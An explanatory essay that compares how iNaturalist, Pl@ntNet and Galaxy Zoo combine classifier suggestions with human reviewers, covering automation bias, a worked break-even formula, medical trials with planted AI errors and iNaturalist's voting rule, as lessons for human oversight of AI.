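# What Species and Galaxy Identification Platforms Teach About Overseeing AI

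## What are these platforms, and why compare them with the oversight of AI?

iNaturalist, Pl@ntNet and Galaxy Zoo are online platforms on which members of the public help to identify what a picture shows: a wild plant or animal on iNaturalist, a plant on Pl@ntNet, a galaxy on Galaxy Zoo. All three also run a classifier, a program that takes an image and assigns it to one of a fixed list of categories. The classifier is fast and usually right. The people are slower, and there are never enough of them. Each platform has therefore had to decide which answers people should check, what they should see while they check, and how much their word should count. Developers who supervise AI systems face much the same decisions.

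iNaturalist accepts photographs and sound recordings of any living thing. Its executive director, Scott Loarie, put the number of monthly users at about six million in a remark that Sunny Skyz's *Everyday People Are Making Scientific Discoveries With This Free App* (2026) quotes, and the site has passed 300 million observations, each a record of one organism at one place and time. Researchers mostly use these records to map where species live, according to UF/IFAS's *Science by the millions* (2025). The number of publications that draw on them has grown tenfold in five years, as Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, report, and the records now turn up in environmental impact statements too.

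Four French research organisations founded Pl@ntNet, which covers only plants. Its coordinator says in Futura-Mobility's *Pierre Bonnet, CIRAD* (2026) that the app has 20 million users a year, 8 million of them with accounts, and has received just over 1.3 billion identification requests since it started. Most people use it out of curiosity. Ecologists use the data to predict where species occur, and public agencies use them to spot invasive plants and estimate pollen. The app covers 85,000 of an estimated 400,000 plant species, including nearly all of the European flora but only a few tens of percent of the flora in tropical countries, according to Bonnet and his colleague Alexis Joly in The Conversation's *Introducing a new citizen science nature app* (2026).

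Galaxy Zoo opened in 2007 with a million galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, and more than 400,000 people took part over the next 17 years, according to The Open University's *Euclid Galaxy Zoo to identify galaxy shapes launches*. Volunteers describe a galaxy's shape rather than name it, by answering questions such as whether it is smooth or has features, and how many spiral arms it has, if any. Astronomers use the answers to study how galaxies form and change, and to find rare objects such as gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose mass bends the light of something behind them. The edition for images from the James Webb Space Telescope started in April 2025 with over 300,000 galaxies, and volunteers made almost a million classifications in its first 200 days, according to Galaxy Zoo's *Almost 1 Million Classifications on GZ JWST!* (2025).

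### One photograph on iNaturalist

Suppose someone photographs a ladybird in a park and uploads the picture to iNaturalist. The site's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* calls a record verifiable if it has a date, a location and a photo or sound, and if the animal is wild.

Two models then produce a ranked list of suggestions. The image model scores species by how closely they resemble the picture. The location model, which iNaturalist calls the Geomodel, uses only the coordinates to estimate which species are likely to occur there. The site reweights the image scores with these estimates, so an Australian beetle drops down the list for a photograph from Ohio, even if it closely matches the picture. In tests that iNaturalist published in September 2023, the top suggestion was right 75% of the time with the image model alone and 87% of the time with the Geomodel added.

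By default, the site shows the observer only the lookalikes that the Geomodel predicts for the area, unless there are none, as iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* explains. This filter removes many implausible suggestions and occasionally the correct one. In the 2023 tests, the filtered set included the right species for 94% of observations.

The observer can pick a suggestion, type another name, or choose a broader group such as "beetles". Say she picks the top suggestion, seven-spotted ladybird. The record then has one identification and the label "Needs ID". A second user later opens it, sees the photograph with a name already attached, and agrees. iNaturalist calls such users identifiers. The general word is reviewer, meaning anyone who confirms, corrects or rejects an answer. Callaghan and colleagues write that most identifiers are experienced, but the site sets no entry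 requirement and gives experts' identifications no extra weight.

Two matching names are enough to make a record Research Grade, iNaturalist's label for a record with complete data and agreement among more than two-thirds of its reviewers. But the ladybird in iNaturalist's *How do Identifications Work?* needed six identifications from five people, because the first two people to name a species named different ones.

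Every week iNaturalist exports its Research Grade records and any later corrections to them, where licences allow, to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), the world's largest database of where species occur. This export is the easiest way for most researchers to get the data, so ladybird photos from a park can end up in a continental distribution map after two people agree on the species.

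The photograph can also become training data. A species enters the image model once iNaturalist holds around 100 photos and 60 observations of it, according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026). The version described there came out in January 2026, used data from the previous November, and covered 112,613 taxa (mostly species, with some genera and families). New versions follow every month or two; iNaturalist (2026) reported another in July. So a name that one version proposed and two people accepted helps to train a later version. The later version is trained on people's corrections, but also on the errors that both people missed.

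The model influences identifications only through the people who accept its suggestions, and it casts no vote of its own. But a name gets the same grade whether two people worked it out themselves or both clicked on the model's suggestion.

### Three ways to divide the work

The ladybird's path is an example of the first arrangement, in which a person confirms a suggestion, meaning an answer that a model shows the person before they decide. Pl@ntNet works this way too. Its user sees several candidate species, each with a confidence level (INRAE, *Pl@ntNet, a success story*, 2026), next to similar pictures from the database. The user validates one or proposes another, and other users can then vote. The main difference from iNaturalist is that Pl@ntNet gives more weight to users with a longer record of correct identifications.

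People and a model can also answer separately, and software can then combine their answers. *Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse* (Fortson, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes several versions of this on Zooniverse, the larger platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo. On Camera CATalogue, a wildlife project, each image used to need labels from five volunteers. Under the newer rule, the software stops collecting labels for an image if the first two volunteers both choose the species the model predicted. This cut human effort by 43% without reducing overall accuracy. Such a match is strong evidence only if the volunteers answer without seeing the prediction.

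The remaining arrangement is routing, in which the model decides the easy cases and people decide the others. Pl@ntNet does this with part of its data. *Pl@ntNet automatically identified occurrences* (Affouard, Joly and colleagues, 2023) contains plant records, published on GBIF, that no person has confirmed. A record qualifies if the model gives its top answer a probability above 0.9 and the species is on a trusted checklist for the area. Pl@ntNet's presentation slides (2024) suggest that these records outnumber the human-validated ones several times over.

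Pl@ntNet uses all three arrangements at once. For its human-validated records on GBIF, it computes a score from the model's output and the names members proposed. This merges the model's answer with the members' answers, but they aren't separate, since the members may well have seen the model's suggestion first.

Galaxy Zoo combines separate answers with routing. Its classifier, Zoobot, scores the images, the system withdraws those that are almost certainly featureless, and volunteers get the rest. *Galaxy Zoo*, the report by Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) on an edition called Cosmic Dawn, refers to "Zoobot-assisted volunteers", but Zoobot assists them by helping to choose the galaxies, not by suggesting answers for them to confirm. A volunteer sees the picture, the questions and some help pages. The data attached to each picture include an identifier, the galaxy's size, brightness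 and estimated distance, and (after volunteers asked) its coordinates and a link to a sky viewer, but not Zoobot's prediction. At the end of the project the team tallied the votes and also ran Zoobot over the whole set, so the human and machine answers can be compared galaxy by galaxy.

The selection may still influence volunteers somewhat. A volunteer who knows that most of the plain galaxies have been removed has a reason to expect features in the ones that are left, though that seems a much weaker hint than a species name on the screen.

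### Confidence, calibration and ground truth

The 0.9 in Pl@ntNet's rule is a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier attaches to an answer. Whether 0.9 is a sensible threshold depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 photographs a top answer with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 of those answers will be correct. A model that gets only 700 right is overconfident, and the rule would then accept three wrong answers in ten instead of the expected one.

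Plants missing from the model's training data make this harder. A classifier can only choose from its list of species, and an unlisted species often resembles a listed one. Bonnet and Joly tell The Conversation that it is very difficult to train the model to distinguish plants that are rare in its database from plants that are absent. For this reason, the app sometimes offers several species.

Checking calibration, or any kind of accuracy, requires ground truth, the answers that count as correct. Each platform gets its ground truth from a different source, and none of the sources is ideal. In October 2024, iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* gave the model's average accuracy as 90.7%, measured against the names on Research Grade records that the model had not seen in training. Reviewers agreed on these names, in some cases after looking at an earlier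 model's suggestion. An accuracy experiment by iNaturalist found that 1% of Research Grade records were wrong and another 8% were uncertain.

Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, identified 98 expert botanists among Pl@ntNet's users and treated the names these experts gave to 26,811 observations as the truth. The experts contradicted one another on only four observations, which the researchers dropped. The researchers acknowledge that a botanist has less information when looking at a photograph than when examining the plant in person.

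Nobody can travel to a galaxy to check a classification. Zoobot predicts what fraction of volunteers would choose each answer. Pearson and colleagues point out that the votes describe how a galaxy appears in the image, and that distant galaxies look smoother than they are because the resolution is limited. A model could therefore match the volunteers perfectly and still get the shape of a distant galaxy wrong.

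### A rater with fifteen minutes

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably judge without help. Some call it "amplified oversight."

A developer might pay a rater to judge a language model's answers. One answer is a page on the history of a drug, with fourteen factual claims about dates, doses and trial results. The rater is not a pharmacologist and has fifteen minutes, enough to check perhaps four claims properly. Her verdict will become training data for the next model, much as the ladybird did. To help her, the developer runs a second model that marks each claim as supported or doubtful.

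Now the developer has to choose how the rater and the second model will work together. The rater could see the marks before she judges, as an iNaturalist reviewer sees the name. She could judge first, and software could merge her verdicts with the marks. Or the second model could settle the ten claims on which its confidence is high and leave her the other four, though the results would then depend heavily on how well calibrated it is. The most obvious limit of the analogy is that a specialist can usually name a ladybird, while there may be no specialist who can judge some of what AI systems produce. But both face the same shortage of human attention, and on the platforms it can be measured.

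Lefort and colleagues released Pl@ntNet data on the plants of south-western Europe, with about 9.0 million votes on 6.7 million observations. Each observation has an average of 1.3 votes, including the vote of the person who took the picture, so most observations had no vote from anyone else. In Galaxy Zoo's Cosmic Dawn project, the first galaxies shown to volunteers each received at least 40 classifications, and the project collected just under four million in a little over six months. ESA's *Euclid Galaxy Zoo* describes a plan to classify hundreds of millions of galaxies from the Euclid space telescope. Volunteers working at Cosmic Dawn's pace would need more than five centuries to give the first hundred million galaxies 40 classifications each.

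When a model is mostly right, it is also harder to tell how well people are checking it. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 photographs out of 100, and an observer accepts every suggestion. A careful reviewer who catches eight of the errors leaves two in the data, while a reviewer who agrees with everything leaves all ten. Yet the second reviewer is still right 90% of the time, and every record she reviews shows two votes out of two. A developer who measures how often raters agree with a model's marks has the same problem, because raters who check carefully and raters who always agree would both show high agreement.

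## How far does a machine's suggestion sway the person who checks it?

How much a reviewer's agreement is worth depends on how she came to give it.

### Anchoring, deference and not looking

A reviewer opens the record of the ladybird in the park, reads "seven-spotted ladybird", looks at the slightly blurred picture and sees seven spots. Without the name, she might have seen six or eight and left the record at "ladybirds". This effect is called anchoring, in which a first answer pulls a later judgement towards it, whether or not that answer is right.

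Another reviewer knows little about beetles but knows that the model's top suggestion is usually correct, so she accepts it. Deferring to the model is often sensible. If she could correctly name 60% of such photographs on her own and the model is right about 87%, she will make fewer mistakes by always accepting its suggestion, unless she can tell when she is right to disagree. But the record then overstates the support for the identification, because iNaturalist counts her agreement as a second opinion when she hasn't really given one.

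And some people click "Agree" without looking at all.

These habits leave the same entry in the database, and they differ mainly in how reviewers handle the model's mistakes. Suppose a model attaches wrong names to twenty photographs. A reviewer who doesn't look accepts all twenty, including the absurd ones. A reviewer who defers overrules the model on the species she knows and accepts the rest. An anchored reviewer rejects the absurd names but accepts a few near misses that she would have identified correctly without a suggestion. An experimenter can also ask people for an answer before showing them the suggestion, or tell them that the name was drawn at random. If their answers still shift towards the random name, deference can't be the reason.

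A name on the screen may also make an expert more careful. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a 2019 forum discussion, covers a test in which experts named photographs without seeing the existing names. A specialist in the South African Proteaceae (the protea family) questioned the need to hide them. The specialist knew the problem groups and said that seeing an existing name in one of them triggered a reflex to check.

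### The break-even condition

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how far suggestions sway people, because it combines cases where a correct suggestion helps them with cases where a wrong one misleads them. Suppose people get 60% of cases right unaided, and a machine gets 90 out of 100 right. When people see its suggestions, their accuracy rises to 85% on those 90 cases and falls to 20% on the other ten. Their overall accuracy rises from 60% to 78.5%, but they now get eight of the ten cases the machine got wrong wrong themselves, compared with four unaided. If their job was to catch the machine's errors, the suggestions have made them worse at it.

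So accuracy has to be split by whether the machine was right. Let p be the share of cases the machine gets right. Let G be the gain on those cases: people's accuracy with the suggestion minus their accuracy without it. Let L be the loss on the cases the machine gets wrong: accuracy without the suggestion minus accuracy with it. The suggestion changes overall accuracy by pG − (1 − p)L, so it helps only if

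p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (G + L). In the example G is 25 points and L is 40, so the machine has to be right in more than about 62% of cases. If the people were already good, and gained only 5 points from a correct suggestion, the machine would have to be right in 89% of cases to make up for the same loss. Skilled reviewers have less to gain from a suggestion, so a machine that helps beginners can harm experts unless the experts also lose less when it is wrong.

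People over-rely on the machine when L is above zero, meaning that they do worse with its help than without it on the cases it gets wrong. They under-rely on it when they reject or ignore correct help, which keeps G smaller than it could be.

The formula treats every mistake as equally serious, which is rarely true. The value of p also has to be right for the group being identified. A model might be right about 95% of birds but only half of the assassin bugs, so its suggestions could help on average while causing many errors in one genus. Even the right p isn't enough to tell whether suggestions help. iNaturalist's figure of 87% for its top suggestion is an estimate of p, and we can't work out G or L from it.

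### Bumblebees, with and without suggestions

Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, measured all of these quantities on an online tool that trains people to identify British bumblebees. The original version showed a photograph, a set of visual features (such as the sequence of stripes on the thorax) and a list of 22 species. When a user selected a feature, the tool greyed out the species that lacked it, but the user could still submit a greyed-out species.

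The later version added a model's three most likely species at the top of the list, with tips for telling them apart. The features worked on these too. If the user selected a stripe pattern that ruled out one of the three, the tool replaced it with the next most probable species that fitted. In both versions the user made the final choice and then learned whether it was right. (The researchers also merged the user's answer with the model's afterwards, using Bayes' rule.)

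There were two sets of pictures. The easy set had 49 images of 12 mostly common species, and the difficult set had 35 images covering 21 of the 22 species, including very rare ones. The model was no oracle. Its top prediction was right for 58.5% of the easy photographs and 45.4% of the difficult ones, and nobody told the users how accurate it was. Sharma and colleagues compared users' accuracy separately for the images where the right species was in the model's original top three and those where it wasn't:

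| Image set | Right species in top three? | Images | Accuracy without suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 41 | 65% | 69% |
| Easy | No | 8 | 35% | 41% |
| Difficult | Yes | 25 | 50% | 65% |
| Difficult | No | 10 | 59% | 59% |

On the difficult set, the correct species was among the machine's top three suggestions for 25 of 35 images, so p is 71% if those count as right. The suggestions raised users' accuracy by 15 points on those images and did not lower it on the other ten. The overall improvement is 0.71 × 15 − 0.29 × 0, or nearly 11 points. With no loss, the suggestions would have helped at any p above zero. Accuracy on the ten missed images would have had to fall by 37.5 points, from 59% to about 21%, to cancel the gain. On the easy set, users did slightly better with the suggestions even when all three were wrong.

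The times also suggest that users weren't accepting suggestions automatically. They took 31 seconds on average without suggestions, the same when the right species was missing from the top three, and just under 29 seconds when it was there. People who accepted whatever came up would have been quick in both cases. On the difficult images where the right answer was among the top three, users still chose something else 35% of the time, which shows some under-reliance, or at least unused help.

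This result is encouraging, but the study's design makes it hard to carry over to other platforms. Sharma and colleagues did not randomly assign users to a version. The version with suggestions replaced the old one in 2020, so the comparison is largely between people who came in different years. Users could also switch the AI off, and did so for about one identification in six, so anyone who found the suggestions misleading could leave the group used to measure accuracy with suggestions. The statistical model allowed for differences between individual users and images, but it can't fully correct for users choosing their own group.

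Ten images are also very few. If users spread their answers evenly, the two 59% figures rest on about 205 unaided identifications and 266 aided ones, so chance could hide a loss of about nine points. Even a loss of that size would leave a net gain on the difficult set. The paper also gives users' overall accuracy on the difficult set without AI as 46.7%, which cannot be an average of 50% and 59%. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the size of the gain is less certain.

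The biggest difference from iNaturalist is the feature filters. A user who noticed that none of the three bees had the right stripes could indicate this with a click, and the tool would show better candidates. Some of the images in the "No" rows may therefore have had the right species in the top three by the time the user chose. The zero loss applies to wrong suggestions that users can refine, and it may not hold when the suggestions are fixed.

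### What iNaturalist's icon can show

iNaturalist does keep one trace of the model's influence. If a user picks a name from the suggestions, a small icon appears next to the identification in the web version of the site. But iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?* warns that nobody can tell from the icon whether the user followed the suggestion or used it as autofill.

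Users were asking for a marker like this by 2018, in cray man's thread *Hoping artificial intelligence IDs will get better*. Cassi Saari, who had spent a long time correcting wrong lacewing identifications, wanted one so that other people would be more hesitant to agree. Susan Hewitt doubted that a label would help, because newcomers assumed that the suggestions reflected the competence of the whole platform, and "computer vision" might sound more reliable to them than human vision. In that case, they would be deferring to a model they overestimated. Similarly, the staff member who presented the accuracy figures in the 2019 discussion *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* said the site hid the model's scores because users would be tempted to rely on them over their own judgement.

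The icon both overstates and understates the influence of suggestions. In *Opinion on the computer vision icon?*, a 2023 thread, experienced reviewers say they click suggestions all the time to avoid typing Latin names. One guesses that at least 95% of their identifications carry the icon. Others type out a name that is already on the screen because they think the icon makes them look like beginners. Readers also learn little from the icon about the second reviewer, who matters most for Research Grade, since she can click "Agree" on the existing name without opening the suggestions. One user proposed a separate icon for these agreements.

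A volunteer tried to analyse the marker in 2021, in *Computer vision performance summary data*, using 150 randomly chosen Research Grade records. The observer had picked the first name from the suggestions in 38% of the records from Android phones, 64% of those from iPhones and 58% of those from the website, or about 56% overall when weighted by how many records came from each. Where observers had supplied the name themselves, the model's first suggestion matched the accepted name for 84% of plants and 89% of birds and insects. So the person and the model would have agreed most of the time anyway, and a match between them is weak evidence that the model swayed the person.

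The sample was small and left out the records where problems are likely. Another user, in *Computer vision performance summary data*, looked through a few hundred recent British fly identifications that carried the icon. Among the records evidently still marked "Needs ID", 22% were wrong and the user couldn't judge another 36%. Among those evidently at Research Grade, 3% were wrong. Even a much larger count wouldn't measure over-reliance, because people turn to the suggestions when they don't know the species. Identifications with the icon could be wrong more often than the rest even if everyone who used the suggestions would have done worse without them.

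In *ID Feedback Loop*, a reviewer reports finding 168 Research Grade records of *Lucilia* blowflies in a group where the species are hard or impossible to separate without very good photographs from several angles. Most looked like the result of people agreeing with each other based on the AI's suggestion, and a few were of a European species that doesn't occur in North America. In *Thoughts on identifications using primarily Computer Vision Model*, a 2026 thread, a fungus specialist describes people identifying pine cones, acorns and pieces of wood as morels. The specialist infers that they followed the model blindly, because that mistake is hard to make with a field guide. As with the twenty wrong names, the absurdity of the errors suggests that people weren't looking.

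Near misses are harder to interpret. *Sinea* is a genus of spiny assassin bugs with two widespread species in North America. The adults differ in tiny structures behind the head, and the nymphs usually can't be told apart. According to *North American Sinea ID and the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem*, a 2025 thread, people first called spiny individuals *Sinea spinipes* because of the name, the model learned from those identifications, and more people then accepted *spinipes* when the model suggested it. One participant checked their own records and found a wrong *spinipes* identification that had come from the model. Another ran the same nymph through the website and the iPhone app. The website displayed "pretty sure" only for the genus, while the app suggested a species.

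But a person made the original mistake, and two people who both think "spiny, so *spinipes*" will agree without any help from a machine. The complaints also come from specialists who went looking for errors in difficult groups. These complaints show that people do confirm the model's mistakes, but not how often.

### Medical trials with planted errors

None of the platform evidence comes from randomized experiments. Medical researchers have run such experiments, and in some they deliberately introduced the errors. They usually call the effect automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. The term covers anchoring, misplaced deference and failing to look.

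A trial run from Lahore between June and August 2025 tested doctors who should have been well prepared, because all of them had first completed training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output, as Akhtar and colleagues (2025) specified in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* lists an enrolment of 44. Using the model was voluntary, according to the trial's abstract, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

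Each doctor worked through six cases and could accept, change or reject ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for doctors given error-free advice, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.

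AI-Rx calls this a reduction from exposure to AI, which isn't quite right, because both groups had AI and differed in whether its advice was right or wrong. So part of the 23 points is help that the doctors in the error group didn't get, and only the rest is harm. The trial can't separate G from L because it had no group that worked unaided. It does show that doctors who had training and were fully free to ignore the machine didn't catch enough of its errors to make them harmless.

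An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a far larger gap. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%. This study also had no unaided ratings for comparison.

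In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and left the model's mistakes uncorrected. A single diagnosis, which was right in 75% of cases, raised the radiologists' accuracy by 5 percentage points compared with working alone, which could easily be chance. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, which was right in 80% of cases, raised it by 12.2 points. A ranked list of five diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, which could also be chance.

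When the model was wrong, between a quarter and a third of radiologists in the single-diagnosis and reasoning groups gave the same wrong diagnosis. In the group with the ranked list, 63% to 80% matched the wrong diagnosis at the top. That is a concern for platforms that present ranked lists, but the result rests on seven cases, and the model didn't fail on the same cases in every format. Spitzer and colleagues also counted any match as following the model, so the figures include any radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone. Seeing a model's reasoning did not bring the same benefit in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study in which physicians answered before and after seeing a model's output. When the output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the reasoning didn't fix this.

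*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below what they managed without it. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which may partly explain why the bumblebee users did so well. They could compare stripes, filter the list and find out after each picture whether they had been right, so they could learn how often the model was wrong. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, started with ten correct suggestions in a row. iNaturalist's reviewers can zoom in and open a field guide, but they also see a model that is right most of the time, and a photograph of a *Sinea* nymph usually shows nothing that would prove the model wrong.

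## How does iNaturalist settle a disagreement when every vote counts the same?

When reviewers give a record different names, iNaturalist uses a formula that counts every identification equally and picks the most precise name with enough support.

Until February 2014, observers controlled the names on their own records, and other people's identifications had no effect unless the observer agreed. In *community identifications* (2014), Ken-ichi Ueda, one of the site's founders, explained that many people upload a few pictures and never return, so reviewers put work into records that could never reach Research Grade. He proposed letting the reviewers' collective answer set the name unless the observer objected.

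### The rule

iNaturalist calls that answer the Community Taxon. A taxon is any named group of organisms, such as a species, a genus or a family. For every taxon that someone has proposed, and every larger group that contains it, the site computes

score = cumulative count / (cumulative count + disagreements + ancestor disagreements)

The Community Taxon is the finest taxon that scores above 2/3 and has at least two identifications, according to iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?*

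A few ladybirds are enough to explain the terms. The ladybird family includes the genera *Coccinella* and *Harmonia*. The seven-spotted and eleven-spotted ladybirds belong to *Coccinella*, and the Asian ladybird belongs to *Harmonia*.

A taxon's cumulative count is the number of identifications of that taxon or of anything inside it. A vote for the seven-spotted ladybird therefore also counts for *Coccinella*, the ladybird family, and every larger group up to all life. Disagreements are identifications on a different branch of the taxonomic tree. A vote for the Asian ladybird counts against the seven-spotted ladybird and *Coccinella* but supports the family, which contains both species. An ancestor disagreement is an identification of a larger group by someone who also disputes the finer name, as in "it's some kind of ladybird, but I don't accept seven-spotted".

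Someone who answers "ladybird family" without disputing anything counts neither for nor against the species. In Ueda's example, two people say "mammal", one says *Homo*, and two say *Homo sapiens*. iNaturalist labels the record *Homo sapiens* because the only two people who named a species agreed.

### Two against one

Suppose two people call our ladybird seven-spotted, and a third correctly calls it eleven-spotted:

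| Taxon | Cumulative count | Disagreements | Ancestor disagreements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-spotted ladybird | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Eleven-spotted ladybird | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Genus *Coccinella* | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladybird family | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The wrong species has exactly two-thirds of the votes, but iNaturalist requires more than two-thirds, so the record falls back to *Coccinella*, the finest group that all three people accept. iNaturalist chose this threshold with this case in mind. In the forum thread *Should an observation's initial ID count the same as subsequent IDs?*, a staff member says that two wrong names followed by a right one is a very common sequence. If the threshold were "at least two-thirds", the record would stay at Research Grade under the wrong species.

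It takes many more votes to get from the genus to the right species. If w people stick to a wrong name, n correct votes score n/(n + w), which is above 2/3 only when n is more than twice w. So the eleven-spotted ladybird needs five correct votes to overcome the two wrong ones, and would have needed three if only one person had been wrong.

| Votes for the wrong species | Dissenting votes that remove it | Correct votes that establish the right species |
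|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |

One dissenter can therefore block a wrong name that has only two votes. Any user can do this at any time, because every record stays open to review, as *About expert verification* points out. But once a third person agrees with the wrong name, a single dissenter can no longer block it, since three votes out of four is 75%. *Less agreeable observations more agreeable text formatting* announced that iNaturalist had removed the "Agree?" button from some identifications on Research Grade records to discourage such redundant votes. Users disliked the change, and the site reversed it within days.

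A record needs far fewer additional votes if the people who made the mistake change theirs. With two wrong votes and one right one, it needs four more correct votes. If one of the first two people switches to the right name, it needs only one more, and if both switch it needs none. But they have to come back to the site to do this. The 2014 rule removed the absent observer's veto but left her vote in place, and each wrong vote that stands adds two to the number of correct votes required.

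The fallback loses more information when the proposed names are further apart. A disagreement between two species of *Coccinella* moves the record up only to the genus, while one between a kingsnake and a rattlesnake, iNaturalist's own example, moves it up to "snakes". The method works because the names are nested, so people who disagree about the species usually agree on a broader group. When a rater and a second model disagree about whether a drug's dose is correct, there may be no useful broader answer that both accept.

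### What a second vote is worth

A second vote is worth less when some reviewers agree without looking. As a hypothetical baseline, suppose a model suggests names for 1,000 records and gets 200 wrong. If every second reviewer looks carefully and repeats the model's error only 5% of the time, 10 wrong records get a second vote, or 1% of the total.

Now suppose 30% of the reviewers agree without looking. They confirm 60 of the 200 wrong names. The careful reviewers see the other 140 and confirm seven. That makes 67 wrong records, or 6.7%, each with a perfect score of 2/2.

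More votes would help, but slowly. A careful reviewer lets through one error in 20, while the average reviewer in the mixed group lets through about one in three. A third vote from the mixed group would reduce the 6.7% to about 2.2%, and a fourth to about 0.75%. It therefore takes three of these reviewers to do slightly better than one careful one. Even this is optimistic, because it treats reviewers' mistakes as independent. Several careful people may misidentify a spiny *Sinea* nymph in the same way, and a third reviewer may be more inclined to agree than the second was, after seeing two matching names on the screen instead of one.

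iNaturalist's own accuracy experiment found a much lower error rate than the one in this example, which isn't meant as an estimate for the site. The site's starting names may be more accurate than the example's, its reviewers may be more careful, or later reviewers may quickly fix the errors that the second one missed.

iNaturalist writes that its algorithm slightly favours dissent because dissenters are often correct. That may sound odd when two people disagree with one, but it makes sense if the second vote is often a copy of the first. Suppose a careful third reviewer now checks the records with two matching votes, and say that all 800 correct names got their second vote. She wrongly disputes 2% of those, which is 16 records. She also disputes about 64 of the 67 wrong ones. She is then right in 80% of her disputes, despite being outnumbered in all of them. If every second reviewer had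 been careful, there would have been only ten wrong names for her to find, and she would have been right in about 37% of disputes. The case for listening to a lone dissenter is stronger when the majority's votes are less independent.

Users copy each other as well as the model. An expert may name a beginner's beetle, and the beginner may click "Agree" out of trust or politeness, which turns one expert opinion into two votes. Ueda thought in 2014 that people clicking "Agree?" too readily was a minor problem. The formula can't discount copied votes, so some users do it by hand. In *Blog Post Discussion*, a 2026 thread about a survey of identifiers, one reviewer describes keeping a mental list of unresponsive "blind agreers". When one of them copies the reviewer's identification, the reviewer deletes their own so that only the copy counts. Another participant writes the name in a comment when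 they don't want anyone to confirm it. Reviewers can also tick a box to indicate that the identification could still be improved, which keeps the record in "Needs ID".

### Disputing a name without having a better one

A reviewer often knows that a name is wrong, or that the photograph can't support it, without knowing the right one. iNaturalist originally treated any broader identification that followed a more specific one as a disagreement, so a person who called a dog a mammal was disputing that it was a dog, perhaps without realising it. iNaturalist announced a change to this rule in *Identification Disagreements Are Now Explicit*, and reviewers who enter a broader group must now say whether they dispute the more specific name.

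If two people say "seven-spotted" and she answers "*Coccinella*, but not certain enough for seven-spotted", the species again scores 2/(2 + 1), and the record falls back to the genus. This is sensible for cases like the *Sinea* nymphs. If reviewers then vote that the identification can't be improved, the record can become Research Grade as a genus.

But a reviewer's disagreement can count against names the reviewer wasn't thinking of. *Ancestor disagreement shouldn't necessarily disagree with child taxon*, a 2025 feature request, describes a clear photograph of a bird. The first person identified it as *Turdoides hartlaubii*, a babbler. The second disagreed and answered only "bird". Three others then identified it as *Pycnonotus cafer*, a bulbul.

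The site treats the second person as having rejected every group between "bird" and the babbler. One of those groups is the perching birds, which also include the bulbul, so the objection to the babbler counts against the bulbul too. With three votes, the bulbul scores 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60%. It needs five votes to become the Community Taxon, but would have needed only three without the second person's objection.

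iNaturalist's *Clarifying Ancestor Disagreements* (2019) acknowledged that most people who dispute a name mean only "not that species". It planned to let reviewers choose between this narrow objection and the broad one, but Scott Loarie later wrote beneath the post that there were no plans to change how disagreements work. He did offer a smaller fix, which the site adopted. If the people who gave the disputed name withdraw it, the objection stops counting as a disagreement.

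The broad objection is useful because it stops people from naming a picture more precisely than the evidence allows. One defender in the 2025 thread imagines a blob labelled an American robin. A reviewer who can tell only that it is a bird would not want her answer to leave it classified as a perching bird just because most bird photographs show one. Another participant, who identifies wood sorrels, can see that a plant isn't a wood sorrel without knowing which order it belongs to, so "flowering plant" may be the most precise answer they can honestly give. The site has the same button for both cases, but in the wood sorrel case the reviewer's honest answer makes the right name harder to reach.

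### The name at the top of the page

The name displayed on a record, which iNaturalist calls the Observation Taxon, can be more specific than the Community Taxon. If two people say "*Coccinella*" and a third says "seven-spotted", the record appears as a seven-spotted ladybird as long as nobody disputes it, although the community has agreed only on the genus. When iNaturalist announced this behaviour, it reported that its staff were split. Some saw no reason to hold back a name that nobody had contradicted. Others expected careless identifiers to push more records towards wrong species, but hoped that fewer people would click "Agree?" just to get a species name displayed.

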